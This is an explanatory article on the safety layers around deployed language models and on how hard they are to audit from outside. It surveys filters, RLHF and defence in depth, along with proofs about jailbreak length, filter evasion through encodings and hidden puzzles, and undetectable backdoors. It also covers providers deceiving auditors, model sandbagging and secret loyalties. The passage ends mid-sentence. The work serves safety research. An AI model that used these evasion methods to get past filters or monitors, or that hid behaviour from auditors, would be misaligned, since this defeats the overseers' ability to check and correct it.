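# Safety layers in language models: whether they can be manipulated and why outsiders struggle to audit them

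## What the safety layers are and who can change them

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of writing, then offer them to the public as chatbots or to other businesses through an interface (an API) for building their own products. After this first training alone, a model has broad abilities but little to prevent it from giving harmful answers. The company that trains or serves it, the provider, therefore adds safety layers, meaning any mechanisms that keep the deployed model's behaviour within the provider's rules. Further training builds some of these layers into the model itself. Others are separate programs, written instructions, or staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

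Users can get past these layers, and the people who control the layers can change them. Outsiders have trouble detecting either because the layers run on the provider's computers and the provider decides which of its rules, logs and test results to publish, though the difficulty varies by layer.

### One request and the checks around it

A programmer might paste a file from her employer's website into a chatbot and ask it to look for security holes. An attacker with the same file could send the same message. The request path described below combines what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their systems in 2026. Other products skip some of the steps, and some of the checks run in parallel.

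The provider first looks at the account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes a programme that gives verified security researchers help that other users cannot get. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the later model GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security work to accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk than to ordinary users. Anthropic releases one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in the safeguards around them.

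Software then places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how the model should behave, in front of the programmer's message. Users usually don't see it. The provider writes one, and a business that builds on the model can add its own. OpenAI ranks these sources in a "chain of command", where the provider's instructions override the business's and the business's override the user's. Neumann and Singh's *Caught in the Cascade* starts its critique of AI auditing from this hierarchy. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Part of the model's good behaviour therefore depends on text that someone can rewrite without retraining anything. OpenAI keeps its rules on when a model must ask before acting on a user's computer in the system message, partly so that it can update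 them quickly.

The next layer is the moderation filter, a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that can block a message, flag it or send it elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two that work in sequence. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, determines what kind of risk the response carries and blocks the high-risk kinds. The programmer's request would almost certainly trigger the fast classifier and ideally pass the slower model's check. Anthropic's checks cover more than the user's latest message, and the company warns that files, search results and stored memories can trigger a block, so a suspicious comment in the pasted file might stop an innocent question.

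Filters come in several makes. An industry association's survey of its members' practice, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), covers three kinds that use a language model or its internals:

- A developer can simply instruct a language model to act as a classifier, which is quick to set up and expensive to run.
- A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build and usually costs less per message.
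- A linear probe is a small formula that reads the main model's internal activity while it composes an answer. It adds almost no delay, though developers generally have to retrain it for every new model.

Cruder tools are also still in use. In October 2025, OpenAI listed blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's fingerprint with those of known forbidden material) among its guardrails.

If the request gets this far, the trained model answers it, answers part of it, or refuses. Output filters check the response, sometimes before it is complete. In OpenAI's higher-risk settings, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check judges the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

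A blocked request does not always end in a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters sent certain questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on this one's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The user would get an answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice about the switch. Businesses that use the API have to set up the switching themselves. The API marks both a filter's block and the model's own refusal as a refusal, and Anthropic says a second field names the classifier responsible.

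The last layer looks for misuse after the fact, including patterns across conversations, because a patient attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps and spread them over weeks or several accounts. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then restrict the account, suggest that its owner apply for trusted access, or ban it. This kind of review requires stored records, and the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's users have to allow 30 days of data retention. OpenAI also runs a related monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself, but its coverage varies by product. On Astra, one programming interface lacks the monitor, while on another it can raise an alert about some requests but cannot pause the conversation.

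Nearly all of this applies only when the provider runs the model. Anyone can download, inspect and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, so someone who runs their own copy can leave out every safety layer except the trained model itself, which they can retrain.

### How RLHF shapes the model's own refusals

Providers can adjust a filter or a system prompt in days or weeks. The model's own refusals come from training. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly.

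Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. They then collect preference data by having the resulting model write two answers to the same prompt and asking a rater to pick the better one. Anthropic uses crowd workers for this and other tasks. For the programmer's file, one answer might explain the flaw and how to repair it, while the other also includes a working attack. A rater whose guidelines put safety first picks the answer without the attack.

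People cannot rate every answer that training will produce, so developers use their choices to fit a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual assumption links these scores to the raters' choices as follows:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores two points higher wins about 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices the raters really made come out as likely as possible. They then train the language model itself to

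maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- **π** is the model under training, understood as a rule that gives every possible answer y a probability π(y | x) for a prompt x.
- **E[r(x, y)]** is the expected reward, the average score when the prompts come from the training collection and π writes the answers.
- **π₀** is the starting model, which stays frozen.
- **KL(π ‖ π₀)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the same prompts and the answers that π writes. It equals zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as π comes to favour answers that π₀ would seldom have given.
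- **β** is a positive number, chosen by the developers, that sets the price of moving away from the starting model.

Without that penalty, training would push the model toward whatever the reward model overrates. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of needlessly long answers that score well.

The objective's exact solution is π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model includes the working attack in 20% of answers and gives the safe answer in the other 80%, and the reward model scores the safe answer five points higher. With β = 1, the attack drops to about 0.17% of answers. With β = 2, it drops only to about 2%. No finite reward would reduce it to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and providers mix RLHF with other methods, such as having an AI system judge answers against written principles.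 Still, the formula is consistent with the Forum's survey, which cautions that current safety training modifies surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

A filter typically uses a classifier to score how likely each message is to be harmful, then blocks everything above a threshold the provider has picked. Lowering the threshold makes the filter miss less harm but block more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. Blocking or declining a harmless request is usually called over-refusal. The provider can reduce both kinds of error only with a better classifier.

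Anthropic has published an account of where it meant to draw the line for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that fewer dangerous ones slip by. A companion post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware. The filters should block all of these.
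- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which security professionals do as part of their jobs. Anthropic expects to block this as well until it has better means of limiting access to people it can trust.
- **Low-risk dual use**, including the search for flaws that other tools can already find. Many such requests pass, and the filters block a large fraction anyway. Most of the safety margin lies here.
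- **Benign use**, such as debugging or repairing known flaws, which the filters should leave alone.

Whether the programmer's request is low-risk or high-risk dual use depends on how hard the flaws in her file are to find, and neither she nor the filter can determine that beforehand.

Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that it would annoy people. At first, it blocked almost every biology question. Two months later, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that biology-related switches to a weaker model had fallen by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic gave no percentage for harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on them.

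*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures both sides of the trade-off. The researchers, from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, applied Microsoft's commercial filter to the user's message, the model's response, or both in 1,250 test conversations, many of them deliberately harmful. Human annotators judged what the user would have seen.

| Where the filter sits | Turns ending in a useful, harmless answer | Turns ending in a harmful answer |
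|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Output only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Input and output | 45.84% | 0.96% |

Filtering the input removed almost half of the useful answers, probably because the models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, already dealt safely with many of the prompts that the filter blocked, for instance by refusing and pointing the user somewhere better. These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, which contains far less harmful content. On 5,654 prompts from a public collection, with a different filter and automatic grading, output filtering again preserved more useful answers, but the gap was much smaller (92.55% useful, against 84.31% with input filtering). In the main test, rewriting flagged responses instead of blocking them raised the useful share to 95.04% and let through the same 30 harmful answers as output blocking.

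Results also differ by subject. On a test set that OpenAI built to be difficult, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

### What several layers add up to

Since every layer misses some attacks, providers stack them, an approach they call defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the same attacks beat all three layers, for example because one rewording defeats them all, the combined miss rate is close to 10%.

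Even a small weakness shared by all the layers lets many more attacks through. Suppose each layer misses 10 in 100 attacks overall, 2 in every 100 attacks use a wording that fools every layer, and the layers' errors on the other 98 are independent. About 2.05% of attacks then succeed, roughly twenty times the rate if all errors were independent, and nearly all of them use that wording.

Filters that make independent mistakes are better at stopping attackers, but they also block more harmless requests, which makes the product more irritating for everyone else. Three filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, if their mistakes are independent, and only 1% if they all block the same requests.

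OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, that is, to make their errors more independent. The counts in Hu and colleagues' main test allow a rough check of how two filters combine. Without a filter there were 46 harmful answers. The input filter alone let through 16, and the output filter alone let through 30. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have let through about 10. They let through 12, which is close given that both filters used the same classifier. But the numbers are small, and nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the filters, whereas an attacker would look for wording that makes the layers fail together.

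### Getting past a layer and changing it

"Manipulation" can mean two things here. The first is that a user gets past a layer from outside without changing it. The usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safety layers are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". In its account of Fable 5, Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, and narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Because the company sets this margin, it has a large say in which jailbreaks count as minor.

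Insiders who control a safety layer can change it by rewriting the system prompt, moving a threshold, retraining the model or changing the rules for flagging an account. Much of this is routine maintenance, and users wanted some of the changes, such as fewer blocks on biology questions. Insiders could use the same controls just as easily for a worse purpose.

Fable 5's launch shows how little of this a user may notice. One of its safeguards silently worsened answers for people who wanted help training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with one that openly sends such requests to Opus 4.8. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that an earlier version of the card had described the original safeguard. The information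 was therefore public, in a document of about 300 pages, but users who received worse answers had no sign that a safeguard was the reason.

Governments can also press a company to change a layer. After US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, the company worked with officials on a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

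The table lists who can affect each layer. An employee can change whatever the provider's internal permissions allow, and to a user the change looks the same as a company decision. Some entries are inferred from how a layer works rather than drawn from a recorded case.

| Layer | Provider and its employees | Business customer | Government | User feedback | What a user can see of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
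| Account checks | Provider sets tiers and risk thresholds; staff review some accounts | Can apply for trusted access and label its own end users | Can order limits on who gets access | Indirect: past behaviour affects an account's rating | A ban or identity check; a stricter setting may look like ordinary refusals |
| System prompt | Provider writes the top-level text; employees with access can edit it | Writes its own, ranked below the provider's | Can press the provider | Complaints may prompt a rewrite | Anthropic publishes its own prompts; a business's prompt usually stays hidden |
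| Input and output filters | Provider writes the rules and sets thresholds; employees retrain the classifiers | Can get looser filters through access programmes | Can press for stricter ones | Reports of wrong blocks can feed into retraining | Often a notice of the block; seldom the threshold |
| Trained model | Provider chooses the data, the raters' guidelines and β; employees run the training | Can retrain a copy where the provider allows it | Can test before release and ask for changes | Ratings and conversations may enter the training data | A new version name and system card |
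| Rerouting | Provider picks the triggers and the substitute model; employees configure them | Has to set it up in Anthropic's API | Acts through the filters | Complaints can change what triggers it | A notice, if the provider shows one |
| Later monitoring | Provider decides what to log and when to act; staff review cases | Can receive alerts from OpenAI's misalignment monitor | Can receive threat reports from the provider | Little | A pause, restriction or ban; not always the reason |

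None of these parties sees the whole system. Neumann and Singh's main complaint about current audits is that they test either the bare model or the finished application and neglect the layers between. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose user writes that she feels overwhelmed. The memory function adds her recent messages about deadlines, the therapeutic guidelines classify her message as a workplace problem, and the safety filter escalates it as possible burnout. Each component works as designed, but testing the model alone would not show how a passing remark became an urgent case. This is a position paper with an invented example, so it shows that layers could interact this way, but not how often they do.

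### Audits, red-teaming and kinds of access

In an independent audit, a party the provider does not control examines the system against stated criteria. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system to find out where it fails. Auditors can use the results, but red-teamers often work for the provider or under contract to it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI had four private organisations attack its safeguards for more than a month. A list of successful attacks is also not enough to determine whether a system meets a standard.

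Access determines what either group can learn. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, as any user does. White-box access lets an examiner inspect or modify the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, code, logs and staff. Intermediate levels of access also exist. For example, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, what it calls grey-box access, which included the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and live labels from the classifiers.

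Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of access an audit needs, but the programmer's case shows roughly what each can reveal. Suppose the chatbot refuses a request on Tuesday that it carried out for her on Monday. An auditor with black-box access can resend the request in many variants and confirm that the behaviour has changed, but often can't tell which layer is responsible. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the weights have changed and whether the model alone would have refused. But the weights do not contain the system prompt, the separate filters, their thresholds or the account's risk rating, so an auditor who compared only the weights would find no difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. To find out whether someone lowered a threshold on Monday night, and who approved it, the auditor needs the change logs and staff who will answer questions.

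## What has been proved about filters, alignment training and outside audits

An auditor who asks for change logs relies on the provider to hand over honest ones. Computer scientists have proved limits on what an outsider can establish when the provider cheats, and on what alignment training and filters can guarantee. A proof applies to all systems that meet its assumptions, including ones nobody has built yet, and to no others. Most of the work in applying these results to a real chatbot is therefore checking whether it meets the assumptions.

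### Training that leaves a little bad behaviour behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability the model gives to a text s, P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. Alignment training makes α small. A prompt can make it large again, because text that is more typical of the bad component counts as evidence that the bad component is the one writing. By Bayes' rule, the bad component's weight after a prompt s is

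α · P₋(s) / [α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)]

Suppose the bad component's weight, α, starts at 0.001, and a user writes ten sentences that are each twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Together they are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, so the bad component's weight rises to 1.024 / (1.024 + 0.999), or about 51%. After twenty such sentences it is 99.9%. If the provider had trained the model until α was a thousand times smaller, or one in a million, the attacker would need twenty sentences instead of ten to reach 51%.

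The general theorem needs two more quantities. The first is a score for every sentence, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), with the bad component's average never rising above some negative number γ. The second, β, measures how far apart the components stay: when the bad component writes, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ grows by more than β per sentence on average. In the example, β is about log 2, or 0.69. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

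(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences pushes the model's expected score below γ + ε, for any positive ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, that comes to 16 sentences.

The first step of the proof is that when the bad component writes n sentences, log(P₋/P₊) averages more than βn, so it must exceed βn for at least one text of that length. The second step is that once a prompt s has made P₊/P₋ small enough, the model's expected score differs from the bad component's by at most 2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(s)/P₋(s), and this bound shrinks toward zero as the prompt grows.

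Under some extra assumptions, the same calculation applies to other layers, which lengthen the attack but don't rule it out. A protective system prompt adds evidence for the good component, as does each refusal during a conversation. In the toy case, if the prompt has five protective sentences that are each twice as likely under the good component, the attacker must write five more. Having the model write 16 answers and picking the best-behaved one adds log 16 / log 2 = 4 sentences to the guaranteed length.

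The requirement that α be greater than zero is easy to meet, because the exact solution of the RLHF objective, given in the previous section, never reduces any answer's probability to zero. The assumption about β is more open to doubt. If a few strange sentences made the good component write much like the bad one, further sentences would provide less and less evidence, and the prompt would need to be longer than the formula gives. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes and assumes nobody adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

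Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They had no way to extract the bad component, so they retrained a copy of the model to stand in for it. The chat model's behaviour approached the copy's after roughly three sentences, and the default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were mild, such as a lack of agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so although the test supports the mechanism, it is weak evidence about whether a 2026 model could be led to give dangerous help. β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before alignment training. The researchers therefore conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

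### Filters that judge meaning

If alignment training leaves harmful behaviour in a model, a provider can try to block it with a filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that look for particular strings from filters that judge what a text means or does. Their first result applies to code and follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter meant to pass exactly the programs that behave acceptably must therefore fail on some programs.

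The theorem's practical implications are limited. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter would also block harmless ones.

The second result does hold for texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that checks only the model's output, and it assumes that the model can encode its answers in any reversible way a user asks for. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version of it should be forbidden too, provided the user can decode it. But for any forbidden text and any allowed text, there is a reversible code that turns the first into the second. Since the filter has no information about which codes the user knows, any allowed text might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. To be consistent, the filter has to forbid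 everything or allow everything.

The argument depends on the filter not having access to the conversation. A filter that also reads the user's request may detect what encoding the user asked for, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not cover this case. Commercial filters often read both the request and the response. The theorem also concerns what a text could mean to some user, so a provider that judges texts by their likely meanings can still classify most of them correctly.

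A third limit is that a filter that examines one conversation at a time, even if it reads each one perfectly, lacks the information to catch a user who splits a forbidden task into harmless pieces across conversations, as the patient attacker in the previous section does. The user must still know how the pieces fit together, which may be most of the expertise needed for a difficult task. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on access controls and on monitoring users, the first and last layers in the request path described earlier.

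### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, because providers want them to be cheap and fast. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this gap can make a filter fail. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which one person can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a fixed amount of computation. The solution to the classic puzzle is the remainder left when a number is squared t times in a row and divided by n, the product of two large primes. Whoever picked the primes has a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

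The proof starts with any program that uses random numbers to choose its words and writes sufficiently varied harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues replace the random numbers with a scrambled message whose key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The scrambled message looks random, so the resulting prompts look like harmless ones. They define a model that recovers the numbers from the prompt, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, unscrambles the message and follows its instructions. A filter can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones if it runs for much less time than the model.

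Four more theorems vary the set-up. Several allow a much stronger filter, but all four rely on an unusual model or an unusual definition of harm.

| What the filter does | What the construction adds | How powerful the filter may be | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | A model that solves puzzles hidden in prompts | Much faster and weaker than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
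| Blocks prompts | A secret key shared by model and attacker | Any polynomial-time program | One-way functions exist |
| Blocks prompts | A public key belonging to the model | Any polynomial-time program | Public-key encryption exists |
| Blocks outputs | A standard of harm that the filter cannot consult | Any polynomial-time program, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites prompts | A model that responds to a hidden mark | Efficient, and limited to a set class of edits | A watermark exists that survives those edits |

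"Polynomial-time" roughly means that the running time stays manageable as the input grows. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but almost all modern cryptography depends on them. Time-lock puzzles need a stronger assumption. A large quantum computer would break the version based on two primes. Newer versions rely on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum attack.

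The larger gap between these theorems and a deployed chatbot is that the theorems only prove that a certain kind of model exists. Ball and colleagues show that one can build a model for which filters fail, and they grant that its behaviour is contrived. They do not prove that filters fail for GPT-6 Astra or Claude. A provider that trained its own model has some reason to think that it does not look for hidden puzzles. The results apply more strongly to someone who must filter a model that an untrusted party built.

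The proofs also don't cover some defences. They concern filters outside the model, whereas a linear probe works inside it and could in principle respond after the model had decoded a hidden message. Another option is a monitor as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy monitor of that kind could simply use it in place of the model. But a provider could have a strong monitor check only the risky conversations. OpenAI's two-stage system partly does this, but if an attacker fools the fast classifier, the slower model never checks the conversation.

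### Explanations and answers from a dishonest provider

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. A rejected guest can see that her shoes are white, but she can't tell from one visit whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

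A dishonest provider can make a decision using features it wants to hide, then find an acceptable rule that would have led to the same decision and present that rule as the explanation. Such a rule always exists, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only acceptable features agree with any single decision. A user therefore can't detect the lie from one explanation, however carefully they examine it.

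An auditor can detect discrimination by comparing two people who match on every acceptable feature. If the service treats them differently, it must be using something else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that every discriminating classifier has at least one such pair, but finding it may require trying every possible input. Pairs were easier to find in their experiment, which trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers. Altering four sensitive features together changed 4.25% of the decisions. By their calculation, a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a discriminatory one, and 2,555 if only the feature for sex and status varied. An organised auditor could test either number, unless the provider capped queries.

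A chatbot that refuses a request and names a rule is giving an explanation of this sort. The auditor's job is harder than the bouncer problem suggests, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later, so one mismatched pair proves little, and the auditor has to compare refusal rates.

An auditor can also measure what the system does, without relying on explanations. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that answers every audit question truthfully and then swaps the model. The new model must give the same answers to the audit questions, in case the auditor checks, but can answer all other questions in any way. The auditor wants to know the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which can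 range from −1 to +1.

If the provider's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the range of gaps still possible after the audit is

2 − (share of group A's cases tested + share of group B's cases tested)

On the untested cases, the new model could favour everyone in group A and nobody in group B, or the reverse. Testing 10% of each group therefore leaves a range of 1.8, out of a possible 2, for the difference between the groups' rates of favourable answers. No strategy for choosing questions does better than random sampling, because the answer to one question places no limit on the answer to any other.

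Godinot and colleagues derive a looser bound for models that can memorise arbitrary answers while remaining accurate elsewhere, as large neural networks often can. In tests of linear models, perceptrons and tree-based models on three tabular datasets, the more flexible models were easier to manipulate, though the effect was much weaker on one dataset. The proofs deal with yes-or-no classifiers and gaps between groups, but the reasoning also applies to the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers. An auditor who tests 5,000 prompts knows the model's answers to only those prompts, out of a practically unlimited number. The audit may therefore describe the tested model accurately and still guarantee almost nothing about the version running the next day.

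### Making it harder to cheat

Cheating during the audit is even easier. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a provider must falsify to pass. If the true gap between the two groups is d, the permitted gap is ε and the smaller group has n cases in the audit, the provider must falsify at least (|d| − ε) · n answers. For an audit with 400 questions split evenly between the groups and a gap 0.01 over the limit, the minimum is 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

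The auditor can plant questions whose true answers she already knows, perhaps from using the public service. If she plants 20 among the 400 and the provider can't recognise them, the chance of catching a provider that falsifies two answers is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or under 10%. If the provider has to falsify 40, the chance rises to 88%. The protocol in the 2026 paper forces the provider to falsify many more answers by hiding which ones the auditor will check. The provider has to answer a much larger set of questions in advance, and the auditor uses a cryptographic retrieval method to collect the answers she wants without revealing which ones they are. The provider could still answer the whole set with a better-behaved model than the public gets, and the planted questions would then be the auditor's main protection.

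Secret knowledge also helps auditors in other ways. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) derives bounds on how much unfairness a platform can hide from an auditor who holds a private set of cases with known correct answers. The set must stay private because a platform that knew the cases could answer them honestly and cheat on the rest. The paper also points out that regulators usually have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives the platforms time to prepare.

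Better access can also provide a guarantee. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that an auditor can detect a provider that overcharges customers by overstating how much text its model processed. The method can use bills collected before the provider knew of the audit, but the auditor needs regulatory or sandboxed access to the model. Billing is easier to audit than safety because a text has a correct token count.

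A model may sometimes mislead its auditors, for instance by performing below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) characterises when auditors cannot detect such underperformance from behaviour alone. The paper treats an evaluation as a way of sorting behaviour into categories, and suggests using either finer categories or a source of information that the model does not control.

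### Hidden conditions in the model

All of these audits sample a model's behaviour, so they can miss a backdoor, a hidden condition that changes what the model does when an input meets it and that is designed not to show up in testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could add a backdoor to any machine-learning model so that an auditor with black-box access could not tell it from the original. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who found an input that set off the backdoor would in effect have forged a signature, and if secure signatures exist, no feasible number of queries would make that possible.

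That construction comes with no guarantee against someone who can inspect the weights. For a narrower class of training methods, which learn from randomly generated features, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights, the architecture and all the training data. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The researchers' result does not cover the methods that produce large language models, but it rules out a general guarantee that white-box access will reveal every backdoor.

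*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another limit on the threat. It covers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples, such as by corrupting the preference ratings used for RLHF. Their backdoor works only if the training process learns the hidden condition from those examples. A defender with white-box access and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. A condition that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for training to install. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the condition was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

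This result is reassuring mainly about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set. A provider's own staff could write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness, and Kaneko excludes both routes from the theorem. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor who has never seen it work doesn't have.

### What it costs to reach the worst case

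The usual reply to impossibility proofs is that they rule out only perfect protection, which nobody needs. No program can identify all malware, but malware scanners are still worth running. Filtering removed most of the harmful answers in the Microsoft and Goodfire experiment, and that reduction is useful even if a perfect filter is impossible. A proof that some attack exists also doesn't show how hard it is to find, and a layer that increases the time needed from an afternoon to several months may stop nearly everyone.

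This reply is fairly strong against the filter theorems. Ball and colleagues answer that theoretical weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed artificial but was used to steal over $60 million in 2016. A single case, picked because the weakness became real, doesn't show how often such weaknesses remain theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) is more relevant, because it applies the idea of a filter weaker than its model to deployed products and reports getting past their filters.

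For alignment training, the theorem also gives the length of prompt an attack needs, which is short. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 for the Llama models and behaviours they studied, and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives prompts of about one to seven sentences, even though the bad component starts with a weight of less than one in ten million. The theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to find the right sentences, which only tests against deployed systems can measure. An attacker who has one working prompt can easily make more. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a system with any adversarial prompts has infinitely many, because one can keep adding harmless text to a prompt that works. Real systems limit prompt length, and the added text might spoil the attack, but a provider that blocks known prompts one by one is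 unlikely ever to block them all.

The reply is weakest for audits, where the proofs describe cheating that is easy to carry out. The provider already controls the system, needs no rare skill, and may have to change only two answers in 400. It must also recognise the auditor, which some companies have managed to do. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what turned up. How often providers of language models do anything similar depends on their incentives and on the penalties for getting caught, which the proofs don't cover.

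Hidden behaviour may also escape an audit without cryptography. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box detection techniques on models trained to favour a particular party under narrow conditions. The detection rate was 0% even when the auditors knew the condition that activated the loyalty. It rose only when they also knew whom the model favoured.

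## Laboratory experiments on alignment training

Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that alignment training leaves some bad behaviour in a model, but it does not show where in the model that behaviour is stored or how easily a user can trigger it. Researchers who can download a model's weights can investigate these questions directly by comparing the model before and after alignment and by retraining it to see what changes. Nearly all of these experiments use open-weight models, most of them far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

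### Where refusals sit in an answer

Much of this work builds on a measurement from 2024. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, wanted to know which tokens of an answer alignment training affects. They used Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, because both companies had released a version from before alignment training (the base model) as well as the aligned one. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, fed each answer to both versions token by token, and compared what the two versions predicted would come next. At position k the difference is

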